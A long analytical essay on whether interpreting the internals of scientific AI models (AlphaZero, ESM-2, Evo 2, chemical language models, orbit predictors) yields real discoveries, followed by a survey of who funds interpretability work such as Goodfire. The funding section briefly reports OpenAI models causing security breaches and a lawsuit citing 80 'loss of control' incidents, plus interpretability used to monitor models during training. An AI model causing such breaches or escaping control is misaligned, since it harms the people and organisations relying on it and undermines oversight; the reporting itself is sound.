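| What remains | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | 0.80 |
| B–C–D | 0.78 |
| A–B–C | 0.35 |
| C–D | 0.74 |
| C | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 |

If a score above 0.7 counts as high, C–D is the rationale. A real molecule has too many possible fragments to score them all, so the team used Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses to explore moves, to try promising deletions first.

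They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The ones that worked against *S. aureus* came disproportionately from the structural classes that the rationales suggested. One class was active against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and bacteria did not readily develop resistance to it. In mice, it reduced the number of MRSA bacteria roughly tenfold in both skin infections and deeper thigh infections.

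This finding is confirmed, because the tests in bacteria and mice didn't depend on the model. But the explanation came from changing the input and watching the output, without interpreting any activations. The search would work equally well on any program that scores molecules, even one without a network. Press and Golubev's method for explaining chess moves is similar in this respect. A discovery can therefore come from accurate predictions, a sensible way to choose among them and laboratory tests, without any understanding of the network's internals.

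Even the rationales may not have been essential. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* reports that an earlier network, trained on 2,335 compounds, led researchers to the antibiotic halicin, which has a new mechanism of action. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the move from halicin to explainable models "a pivotal maturation". It says halicin lacked a mechanistic explanation, citing its similarity of about 0.21 to known antibiotics. This score is the number of structural features two molecules share, divided by the total number found in either one. The low score shows that halicin was structurally unusual, but not whether anyone could explain the prediction.

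Rationales help chemists choose which molecules to test. They group a long list of promising molecules into a few families, and they let a chemist discard a molecule whose score comes from the core of a familiar antibiotic. A family also gives chemists a shared structure to vary when they try to improve a drug.

A rationale identifies which part of a molecule produces the prediction, but doesn't explain why that part kills bacteria. Wong and colleagues needed further experiments to learn that the compounds seem to disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. A fragment may also be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's score for it less reliable. The method suits molecules because chemists already think in terms of substructures. It would be harder to use in chess, where deleting pieces usually changes the problem completely and a concept like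 regrouping the queen and rooks isn't a subset of the board.

### Inside models that read SMILES

Research on the internals of chemical models is recent and fairly limited. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trained SAEs on different kinds of chemical language model, and nearly everything they found was already in textbooks.

In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) give the most detailed account of how such a model works. They trained a network with 25 million parameters on about 300 million drug-like molecules to write SMILES strings one token at a time. Removing a random attention head left an average of 90% of the generated molecules valid. One head gave 31% of its attention to the digit that opened the ring being closed, but removing it still left 80% valid. Removing another head, which barely attended to that digit, left only 25%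 valid, so judging the two heads by attention alone would have picked out the less important one.

The team also probed for remaining valence, the number of bonds an atom can still form. A carbon atom forms four, so one that already has a double bond and a single bond has one left. The probe was right 99% of the time. Steering the model along the probe's direction made double and triple bonds more likely and single bonds less likely, though it rarely changed which bond the model chose. The model had therefore learned a basic rule of chemistry from strings alone.

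#### Features for chemical groups

SAEs recover many familiar chemical groups. For example, Varadi and colleagues found a feature for fluorine attached to aromatic carbon. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) applies an SAE with 6,144 features to SMI-TED, which compresses a whole molecule into 768 numbers. The best feature for nitrate groups, which occur in about 0.1% of the molecules, had a perfect F1 score of 1.000, while the best neuron scored 0.056.

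The gap is impressive, but scores for rare groups can depend on very few molecules. The best feature for cyanamide had an F1 of 0.667, which one correct detection and one error would give. In a few examples, Cohen and colleagues also removed a feature before SMI-TED turned its numbers back into a molecule. Removing the carbonyl feature replaced the carbonyl with a chain of five carbons and left the rest of the molecule's core unchanged. This shows that the model uses the feature, but gives no new information about carbonyls.

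Some features reflect how a molecule is written as a string more than the molecule itself. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, trained SAEs on five layers of MolFormer, a model trained to fill in blanks. Many features in the early layers tracked a token's position in the string. As a result, rewriting a molecule as a different valid string changed the activations more than corrupting the string so that it no longer described a possible molecule. A chemist looking for new chemistry in these features would first have to rule out effects of notation, for example by keeping only features that are active on the same atoms however the molecule is written.

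#### Features for what molecules do

Features that correspond to biological effects would be more interesting, since nobody can reliably predict those effects by reading a structure. Kenneth and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE features to predict 21 properties relevant to drugs, and the features did better than the alternatives on 16 of them. For predicting whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria, the three most important features were active on nitrogen–nitrogen bonds, nitro groups and azides, which all occur in known mutagens. The data came from laboratory tests, so this is a well-supported recovery of existing knowledge.

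They came closest to a new finding with CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs. One influential feature with no clear meaning was active on an oxygen atom between two aromatic rings, and it distinguished two similar molecules, only one of which blocks the enzyme. Predicting which other molecules with such an oxygen block CYP2C9 would turn this into a hypothesis, but one pair is too little evidence to base it on.

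Cohen and colleagues describe a feature that was active on only three compounds, all of which act on opioid receptors. Two are closely related, but the third has a quite different structure. From this they make the bolder suggestion that SMI-TED captures something related to pharmacological behaviour as well as structure.

The feature's match with opioids could plausibly be a coincidence, because an SAE has so many features to choose from. Suppose a database has 50 classes of drug, each covering 1% of the molecules. The probability that two unrelated molecules share a class is $50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$, so among 1,000 features that are each active on just two unrelated structures, about five would match a class by chance. The compounds' opioid activity was also already on record, so the feature offers no new prediction to test in a laboratory.

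The same study gives little reason to expect SAEs to improve predictions. For mitochondrial toxicity, SAE features scored 0.606 and the original neurons 0.603 (higher is better). But the SAE classifier used only 19 features, compared with 213 neurons, which makes it easier to inspect.

### Models of materials and forces

Studies of interatomic potentials have mostly used probes or methods that split a prediction into parts. In *Beyond Scaling*, Hattori, Nakano and Vashishta (2025) split the energy predicted by Allegro, a potential trained on molecular data, into contributions. From these they obtained the energies needed to break particular bonds, which agreed with published values. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) reports that linear probes can read bond energies, bond orders (whether a bond is single, double or triple) and atomic charges from Allegro and another potential, MACE. Neither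 potential was given these quantities in training.

These results recover known chemistry, perhaps of a kind that is easy to recover. A carbon–carbon bond is about 1.54 ångströms long if single, 1.34 if double and 1.20 if triple, so a probe could estimate bond order from distance alone, which is part of the input. *In the age of big data and AI* calls the result unsurprising, since these networks work with interactions between neighbouring atoms. It adds that the activations do not replace simple quantities that chemists can reason with.

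Probing studies need baselines that include such obvious information. *Atom-JEPA* (2026) includes some for a model of crystals. The model's activations alone predicted volume per atom worse than a baseline that used only a crystal's composition and size. But adding the activations to a stronger baseline that also described the crystal's geometry increased the predictable share of variation in formation energy from 86.1% to 90.8%. The activations therefore contain useful information that the stronger baseline leaves out, though we can't tell from the improvement what that information is.

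*Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (2026) found that composition was the easiest property to reconstruct from MACE's activations. Tests on materials made only of carbon, which composition can't distinguish, showed that the activations also contain information about structure.

### Why there is so little

Small model size is one possible reason. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that all MACE models have only two layers, and *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that such potentials describe each atom with just a few hundred numbers. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Simon and Zou found many interpretable features in the smallest ESM-2, which has only 8 million parameters.

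Kenneth and colleagues blame a lack of annotations, because chemistry has no standard set of concepts like those in the protein and DNA databases. This is true of function but less so of structure, since they matched features against nearly 5,000 structural patterns that software can locate exactly in any molecule. But a chemist can also see a nitro group by looking at the molecule. The label on a feature that detects one just describes the input, so the feature is closer to one for glycine than to one for a zinc-binding site.

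Chemists also have good alternatives, such as molecular fingerprints, which list the small groups of neighbouring atoms in a molecule and are easy to calculate and read. Varadi and colleagues compared fingerprints with SAE features on 30 tasks of predicting how strongly molecules act on biological targets. The average error was 0.689 for fingerprints, 0.730 for SAE features and 1.057 for the raw activations. SAE features beat fingerprints on four tests of how the body absorbs and processes drugs, but networks trained specifically for those tests did better still. For materials, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) says that well-chosen physical descriptors with a conventional model remain competitive on some tasks.

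Researchers can also explain interatomic potentials with relevance propagation, which divides a prediction among a network's inputs layer by layer while keeping the total constant. *Peering inside the black box* (2024) applies it to simplified simulations in which one bead stands for several atoms. The method divides the predicted energy into contributions from interactions between two, three or more beads, terms that physicists already use.

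A further reason, which applies mainly to interatomic potentials, is that they usually learn from quantum-mechanical calculations and so approximate a theory people already have. A researcher who wants a bond's energy can run the calculation. These networks might still contain a useful regularity that nobody has noticed in the calculated results. But M−H, the knowledge that a model contains and people lack, is likely to be larger in networks trained on laboratory measurements that no theory predicts well, such as the networks Wong and colleagues used to find their antibiotics.

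## When reading a model reveals something about the world

Two questions apply to every case so far: how new the result was, and whether anyone had to open the network to get it.

| Model | What researchers extracted | Grade | Was opening the network necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess concepts taught to four grandmasters | Hypothesis | Unclear, because no control group learned from positions chosen without the vectors |
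| ESM-2 | Features for known sites and domains | Recovery | Yes, but only to learn about ESM-2 |
| ESM-2 | A Nudix label and hundreds of domain labels | Missing annotations | Probably not, because sequence or shape searches might find them |
| ESM-2 | Sugar-binding sites | Hypothesis | Unclear, because nobody has compared other methods |
| Evo 2 | A prophage feature | Recovery | No, geNomad does better |
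| Nucleotide Transformer | Viral DNA in the training data | Confirmed, but about a database | Not in principle, though it told researchers where to look |
| Pleiades | DNA fragment length as a marker of Alzheimer's | Hypothesis | No, though it gave Goodfire the idea |
| Geneformer, scGPT | Known pathways, little about regulation | Recovery | No, the pathways were already in databases |
| MolFormer, SMI-TED | Chemical groups | Recovery | No, chemists can see them in the formula |
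| Wong and colleagues' graph networks | A structural class of antibiotics | Confirmed finding | No, the team used only inputs and outputs |

No row has a confirmed finding about nature that someone reached by examining a network's internals.

### From a feature to a discovery

To get from a network's internals to a discovery, five things have to be true:

1. The model learned a real regularity.
2. The tool, such as an SAE or a probe, found it.
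3. The researchers interpreted it correctly.
4. Science didn't already know it.
5. It holds outside the training data.

The claim fails if any of the five conditions fails. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

Findings from interpreting Geneformer and scGPT are open to doubt because the models probably learned little about gene regulation. The interpretation tool is also a source of doubt when single directions represent the knowledge poorly, as with the tree of bacterial species in Evo 2.

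Interpretation is the weakest part of the chess research, because nobody can say clearly what the new concepts are. The main doubt about Evo 2's prophage feature is also about interpretation, since the feature may respond to any DNA that looks out of place rather than to prophages specifically.

The chemical groups and the annotated protein sites do not meet the novelty condition. Fragment length is somewhat more novel, but it is weakest on the last condition because Goodfire tested it on only 25 people. The sugar-binding sites have had no outside test.

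New features are also harder to interpret than known ones. The best evidence that a feature represents zinc fingers is that it activates where a database marks them, but that match also shows that the feature isn't new. A feature that matches no database annotation might be new, but it lacks this evidence of what it represents. Experiments can support an interpretation that no database contains.

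### The objection that a model is not the world

Posner and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, in training. In their words, "interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world".

Some researchers argue that science explains observations with mechanisms, which consist of variables and reusable rules for how they change. In a standard example from philosophy, one can use the angle of the sun to calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, or the shadow from the height, but the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. A network trained to predict one from the other doesn't need to represent which explains which. Predictive training rewards any calculation that gives the right answer, so the network may contain no mechanism for an interpretability tool to find.

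Posner and colleagues accept that SAEs recover binding sites and motifs from protein models, but they contrast this with the poor single-cell results. Their starkest example is about planets, where physicists know the true mechanism.

#### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation,

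$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $F$ is the force between a planet and its star, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, with the position of every body recorded at regular intervals. Each coordinate was split into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens, and a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token. On orbits it hadn't seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet stayed where it was.

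Vafa and colleagues then trained copies of the network on small new tasks and examined how the copies generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe, though it tests the network's outputs rather than training a classifier on its activations. Newton's mechanics describes each moment of an orbit by its state, which consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. They reasoned that a network relying on these states, once trained on a few values of a simple function of the state, should give similar answers for similar states. Across 100 such tasks with 100 examples each, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

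They also gave the network the true force vectors at 1% of the points on our own planets' orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they trained it to predict the size of the force across 10,000 solar systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance.

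This test could be unfair, because a planet's orbit depends very little on its mass. A planet ten times heavier would follow nearly the same path around a star, but the force on it would be ten times greater. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong law. A simple nearest-neighbour method recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible, though that method received the masses directly.

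Networks trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly. The moves they ranked highest were legal more than 99% of the time. But one that Vafa and colleagues trained to reconstruct the board had kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict moves. Its reconstructions often had pieces wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

#### Ellipses or forces

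*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa's team encoded positions. The 7,000 position bins start out as unrelated tokens, so the network has to learn which ones are neighbours. In the trained network, a linear probe could account for only 86% of the variation in the bins' true coordinates, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

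Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. These are the shares of variation ($R^2$) that linear probes recovered:

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
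| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, and continue the curve. With only two, it has to work out the star's pull, because for short time steps

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t(\Delta t)^2$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line, and the last one bends its path.

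So ordinary predictive training can produce something like a real mechanism. But Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they knew Newton's mechanics needs only two positions. The networks with longer histories made better predictions, so anyone who studied the internals of the best predictor would have found ellipses. Posner and colleagues propose building variables and reusable mechanisms into networks from the start, though they leave open whether larger predictive models might develop them anyway.

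Kepler's laws, including the finding that planets move in ellipses, were a major discovery decades before Newton explained them. Similarly, if a blood marker predicts a disease, doctors can use it before anyone knows why it works. The objection is therefore strong against claims about causes, such as which gene controls which, but much weaker against claims about patterns, such as where a protein binds sugar.

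Both studies depended on knowing the answer in advance, which is a more awkward problem. Vafa and colleagues had to specify Newton's variables to run their test. Liu and colleagues had to choose to probe for forces and ellipses, and they acknowledge that a network that represents forces accurately still doesn't output Newton's equations.

### Settling for testable hypotheses

One reply to Posner and colleagues is that a model's internals only have to lead researchers to hypotheses that pass tests more often than hypotheses from other sources, and don't have to contain a mechanism. Hu and colleagues take roughly this view, as does Goodfire with its "hypothesis triage".

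The cases provide very little evidence on how often this works. No laboratory seems to have tested the hypotheses from ESM-2. Fragment length did well in one small test, but Kendiukhov's predictions from links between features did barely better than chance in a much larger one.

The reply also requires hypotheses specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "sugar binds at these amino acids." A chess vector without a description doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a short amino acid pattern with no suggested function.

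### Comparisons that would show what interpretation added

Even a long run of confirmed hypotheses wouldn't show that interpretation had produced them. People who study a model's internals also know their field, choose good data and run ordinary statistics, and any of these could have led to the hypotheses. Several kinds of comparison would help distinguish the effect of interpretation from the effects of these other factors, and researchers have already run some of these comparisons on scientific models.

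#### Simple statistics on the same data

Researchers don't need a network to find a pattern they could find by counting. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) tested whether five DNA models had learned more than counting could reveal, using 57 tasks such as recognising splice sites and promoters (stretches of DNA where cells start copying a gene).

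Their baseline records how often each string of six nucleotides occurs. With strings of three, for example, ACGTACG contains ACG twice and CGT, GTA and TAC once each, so ACG has a frequency of 2/5. For strings of six there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ frequencies. They trained classifiers on these frequencies, on each model's final-layer activations, and on both together:

| Model | Tasks (of 57) where counting beat the activations | Average change in MCC from adding activations to counts |
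|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 | +0.072 |
| Caduceus | 26 | +0.022 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 |
| Evo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 52 | −0.075 |

Evo 2 may still contain biological knowledge that this test missed, because Civale and colleagues used the last layer of a small version and averaged it over each sequence, while the prophage feature comes from layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version. But the result shows how much apparent biological knowledge might be explained by counting, and it makes NTv3 look like a better model to study.

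One test of whether NTv3 uses the order of nucleotides was to shuffle each sequence without changing any of its six-letter counts. NTv3's average score fell by 0.079 even after the classifier was retrained, compared with 0.013 for DNABERT-2.

Kendiukhov studied the attention weights of single-cell models and found that they reflected protein interactions in the early layers and gene regulation in the late ones, but the weights performed worse than simple statistics about individual genes. A network can therefore contain recognisable biology that adds nothing to what can be learned directly from the data.

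#### Supervised probes

When labels exist, a probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE. In the hackathon preprint *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) compared how well the two methods found antibiotic-resistance genes in bacterial genomes, using layer 26 of Evo 2. They paired each of 2,229 resistance genes with another gene from the same genome, nearly always of similar length and GC content, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting these properties instead.

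A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.888, and a probe that also learned how to weight positions reached 0.977. Some features in Goodfire's SAE were associated with resistance, but they were less consistent than the probes. Lindsey and colleagues' prophage test had the same result.

Performing worse than a probe is a bad sign even for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) meant to find unlabelled properties. If an SAE represents a well-known property unreliably, it probably does no better with unknown ones.

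#### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

An SAE trained on a network with random weights shows what the method finds when the network has learned nothing. When Simon and Zou ran this control for ESM-2, none of the SAE's features matched a biological annotation.

The results for language models are less clear. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on random networks often scored about as well as SAEs trained on trained ones when software wrote and graded the descriptions of their features. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, the trained network had a clear advantage on most measures that use labels, but only a slight one on automatic descriptions.

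The difference between proteins and text makes sense because a word has meaning on its own, so a feature that detects one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. A single amino acid means much less, and a feature can match a whole protein domain only if it combines information from many positions. A match with a labelled domain is therefore stronger evidence that the network has learned something than a plausible description is.

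Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. They constrained either the SAE's feature directions or its activation patterns to random values. The best of these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. The same check on ESM-2 would show how many of the features that match Swiss-Prot depend on the dictionary the SAE learned.

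#### Blinded choice among hypotheses

The most direct test would compare hypotheses instead of features. Researchers would collect equal numbers of hypotheses from a model's internals, a statistical screen and specialists, then have someone rewrite them all in the same style without naming the source. Other specialists would choose the ones they thought worth testing. A laboratory would test every hypothesis, including those the specialists rejected.

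A blinded test would show whether the model's hypotheses are true more often, and whether experts can tell. Blinding matters because people may favour or dismiss a suggestion when they know an AI model produced it.

A test needs about 60 hypotheses from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 30% at the 5% significance level. That would be far too many for blood markers but reasonable for proteins, where one deep mutational scan covers many variants. None of the cases in the table included a test like this.

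### Discoveries by general AI systems

A general AI system offers an alternative to interpretability. It can search a database, propose a discovery and explain it in ordinary language, so nobody has to work out what a feature means.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how researchers at the company's new biology laboratory asked the Claude model to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resemble a CRISPR array and sit beside a gene for the enzyme and a gene for an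 unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART.

Anthropic's scientists then built the system in the laboratory. The Financial Express article *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that the array produces distinct short RNAs. Its headline goes much too far, because nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic says early experiments suggest ART may be programmable, like CRISPR. Other scientists had not reviewed the preprint when Anthropic announced it.

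ART does better on the same five conditions than most of the cases from interpretability, though it is weakest on novelty. Anyone can look up the repeats in the sequences, and the claim about short RNAs has passed a laboratory test.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the account of Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He says his team had studied these enzymes for four years without publishing and had shared its findings with Claude while using it for research. He wants to know whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or drew on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input. The question was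 still unresolved in late September 2026.

The dispute bears more on who deserves credit and how capable Claude is than on whether ART is real. If anything, the Copenhagen team's work makes it more likely that ART is real. So does the work of a Stanford team that, according to Hindustan Times, independently described a comparable but distinct system.

Reading a network's internals seems unnecessary for discoveries like this one, because the evidence was in the DNA sequences and Claude could point it out in words. Evo 2's prophage feature also pointed to odd stretches of DNA, but people had to work out what they were.

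General systems may be less useful for patterns that are hard to put into words. Press and Golubev found that language models mostly described surface features when asked directly to explain chess moves. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in an orbit and ten true force values, without telling them what the values represented. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. Newer models may do much better at both tasks.

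Even a very capable general AI system couldn't read billions of DNA fragments one at a time. Like people, it would have to run statistics or train a specialised network. If the network clearly beat the statistics, the system would still need to find out what the network had learned. General systems could produce more networks worth studying and also make them easier to study. Language models already write descriptions of features, and agents that can search 200,000 genes could check those descriptions against databases and propose experiments.

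Interpreting the internals of general-purpose models might also be useful. The Copenhagen dispute is partly about what information Claude already contained, which can't be determined from its written explanations. If the version of Claude that ran the search had features for ART-like arrays, that would be some evidence that its training data included them, although Anthropic's training records would be much better evidence.

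## Who pays for this work, and whether they would pay without the safety motive

Funders often support research for years before it produces anything, so the lack of a confirmed finding doesn't stop science from paying for interpretability. But the claim that science could support ambitious interpretability without any help from concern about AI safety depends on four premises:

1. Discoveries from models' internals are valuable to somebody.
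2. The payer captures enough of that value to make paying worthwhile.
3. Some of the money goes to general methods, and not only to applications.
4. The money would keep coming if safety funding stopped.

Goodfire is the main evidence, since it offers interpretability to scientists as well as to companies that build language models.

### Goodfire's three funding rounds

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Main uses in the announcement |
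|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Debugging and editing generative models |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform for understanding and controlling models |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Designing models, and scientific discovery |

The three rounds add up to $207 million, though Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* gives a total of $209 million. The last round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, and the company doesn't appear to have announced another by mid-November 2026.

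Goodfire did not mention science in its first announcement, but gave it more prominence in later ones. In 2024, the company presented itself as a maker of tools for developers. It cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour, and said it aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". Around the end of that year, its website described its mission as solving "the technical alignment problem", or getting powerful AI systems to do what people intend.

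Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* is mostly about businesses that want to understand and control their models. For science, it cites Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, who credited Goodfire's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2. But nearly all the Evo 2 features published so far match known biology.

By February 2026, Goodfire was presenting science as one of two main uses of interpretability. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* puts the other use first: "intentional design", or using interpretability to train, debug and monitor models. The main example is a language model that hallucinated half as often after training guided by interpretability. For science, Goodfire cites the chess study and the proposed Alzheimer's marker. Near the end, it returns to alignment, which it calls nonnegotiable,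 and describes its mission in terms of alignment.

The announcements combine three motives: safety, science and commercial control of language models. The commercial motive takes up the most space, and it doesn't depend on fear of a catastrophe. A bank wants its chatbot to stop inventing facts whether or not it worries about AI safety. Interpretability may therefore already have a source of money besides concern about safety, but that source looks more like demand for business software than demand for science.

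The investors' statements fit this, and none of them puts biology first. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures talked about helping enterprises control their AI systems, and Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed talked about a basic building block for AI developers. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* mentions the life sciences, but the firm attributes its investment largely to having known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years.

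Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a reason for investing that was closer to safety. He called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making networks understandable and steerable, which he considers essential for developing powerful AI responsibly. But Anthropic invested only $1 million, or 2% of the Series A, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news article from IT之家 that relays reporting by The Information. Goodfire doesn't name Anthropic among its Series B investors. Anthropic's reputation may have attracted other investors, but the money it contributed can't have been essential.

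### Science partners and the missing revenue figures

Goodfire's scientific partners include the Arc Institute (Evo 2), Prima Mente (the Alzheimer's marker), Mayo Clinic (EVEE) and the materials company Radical AI. When the Mayo collaboration began in 2025, Goodfire also hoped it would reveal new biomarkers and expose spurious correlations in medical models.

None of these agreements is known to bring Goodfire revenue. Goodfire advertises to life-science companies on its page *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, which invites them to request access but lists no prices. The page presents the work with Arc, Prima Mente and Mayo as research and doesn't say whether any of the three paid for it.

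Mayo, a hospital group, has a financial interest in the technology, and Goodfire says Mayo will spend any revenue it receives on patient care, education and research. This could mean Mayo gets shares or royalties in return for data and medical expertise. No other financial details about Mayo have been published, so we don't know whether it also pays a fee.

Goodfire refers to its "customers", so it presumably has some revenue, possibly including some from scientific work. But a start-up can also benefit from an unpaid collaboration, which gives it data, a respected partner and a result to show investors. The list of partners is therefore good evidence that scientists want to work with Goodfire, but we can infer little from it about what they would pay.

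Radical AI is the closest example of a customer that might pay for this work without a safety motive. According to Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability*, the company combines its own AI models with automated laboratories, and it raised $55 million in a round led by RTX Ventures that included Nvidia's venture arm. Such a company could find a material by interpreting its model, then make, test and sell it, even if it didn't care about AI safety. It isn't known whether Radical AI pays Goodfire.

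Goodfire's valuation doesn't show that science customers will pay either, because investors are betting on future revenue from every source. Suppose the Series B investors want the company to be worth five times as much, or $6.25 billion, and a buyer would pay ten times its annual revenue. Goodfire would then need $625 million in annual revenue, or 125 science contracts at $5 million a year each. Investors who expect that return are probably counting on customers that build or use language models.

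### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

An AI developer proposed the largest known sum for Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

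According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The two companies didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. If this account is right, they turned down the offer because of what they expected to earn from AI developers. The account doesn't mention hospitals or drug companies.

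In November 2026, OpenAI instead gave Goodfire and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, analysing models during training to find unexpected behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI was under pressure because it had promised independent assessments under a White House accord, and because California had sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

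This agreement may not bring revenue either. METR, another of the four, says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). However, Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reports that OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing. Goodfire's terms could resemble either arrangement.

The OpenAI talks are strong evidence of demand for interpretability, but it is hard to say how much of that demand comes from concern about safety. A company that can't control its models faces lawsuits and may have to delay products, so it has a commercial reason to understand them even if its managers don't fear a catastrophe. But those risks exist partly because regulators and courts worry about safety, and OpenAI would probably pay less if they stopped worrying.

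### What a discovery is worth to the customer

A new antibiotic, enzyme or diagnostic test could be valuable, but a customer should pay for interpretability only to the extent that it works better than the next best way of finding one.

Suppose a company can test 20 hypotheses, and each true one is worth $2 million to it. If 10% of the hypotheses from ordinary statistics are true, it can expect two successes, worth $4 million. If interpretability raises the rate to 15%, it can expect three, worth $6 million. The company should therefore pay at most $2 million more for interpretability than for statistics, and nothing extra if the two methods do equally well.

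This is a problem for the Alzheimer's marker, which a statistical screen could also have found. It is a bigger problem for Evo 2's prophage feature, because geNomad is better at finding prophages. The argument for funding is stronger for scientific questions that ordinary statistics would struggle to answer, but nobody has shown yet which questions those are.

A customer also has to be able to keep some of a discovery's value. This is hard with a blood marker based on the lengths of DNA fragments, which any sequencing laboratory can measure. Patents may not help much. In *Ariosa v. Sequenom* (2015), a US appeals court ruled that a patent on testing a pregnant woman's blood for fetal cell-free DNA was invalid because it covered a natural phenomenon and routine methods of detecting it. A patent on fragment lengths as a marker for Alzheimer's could face the same objection.

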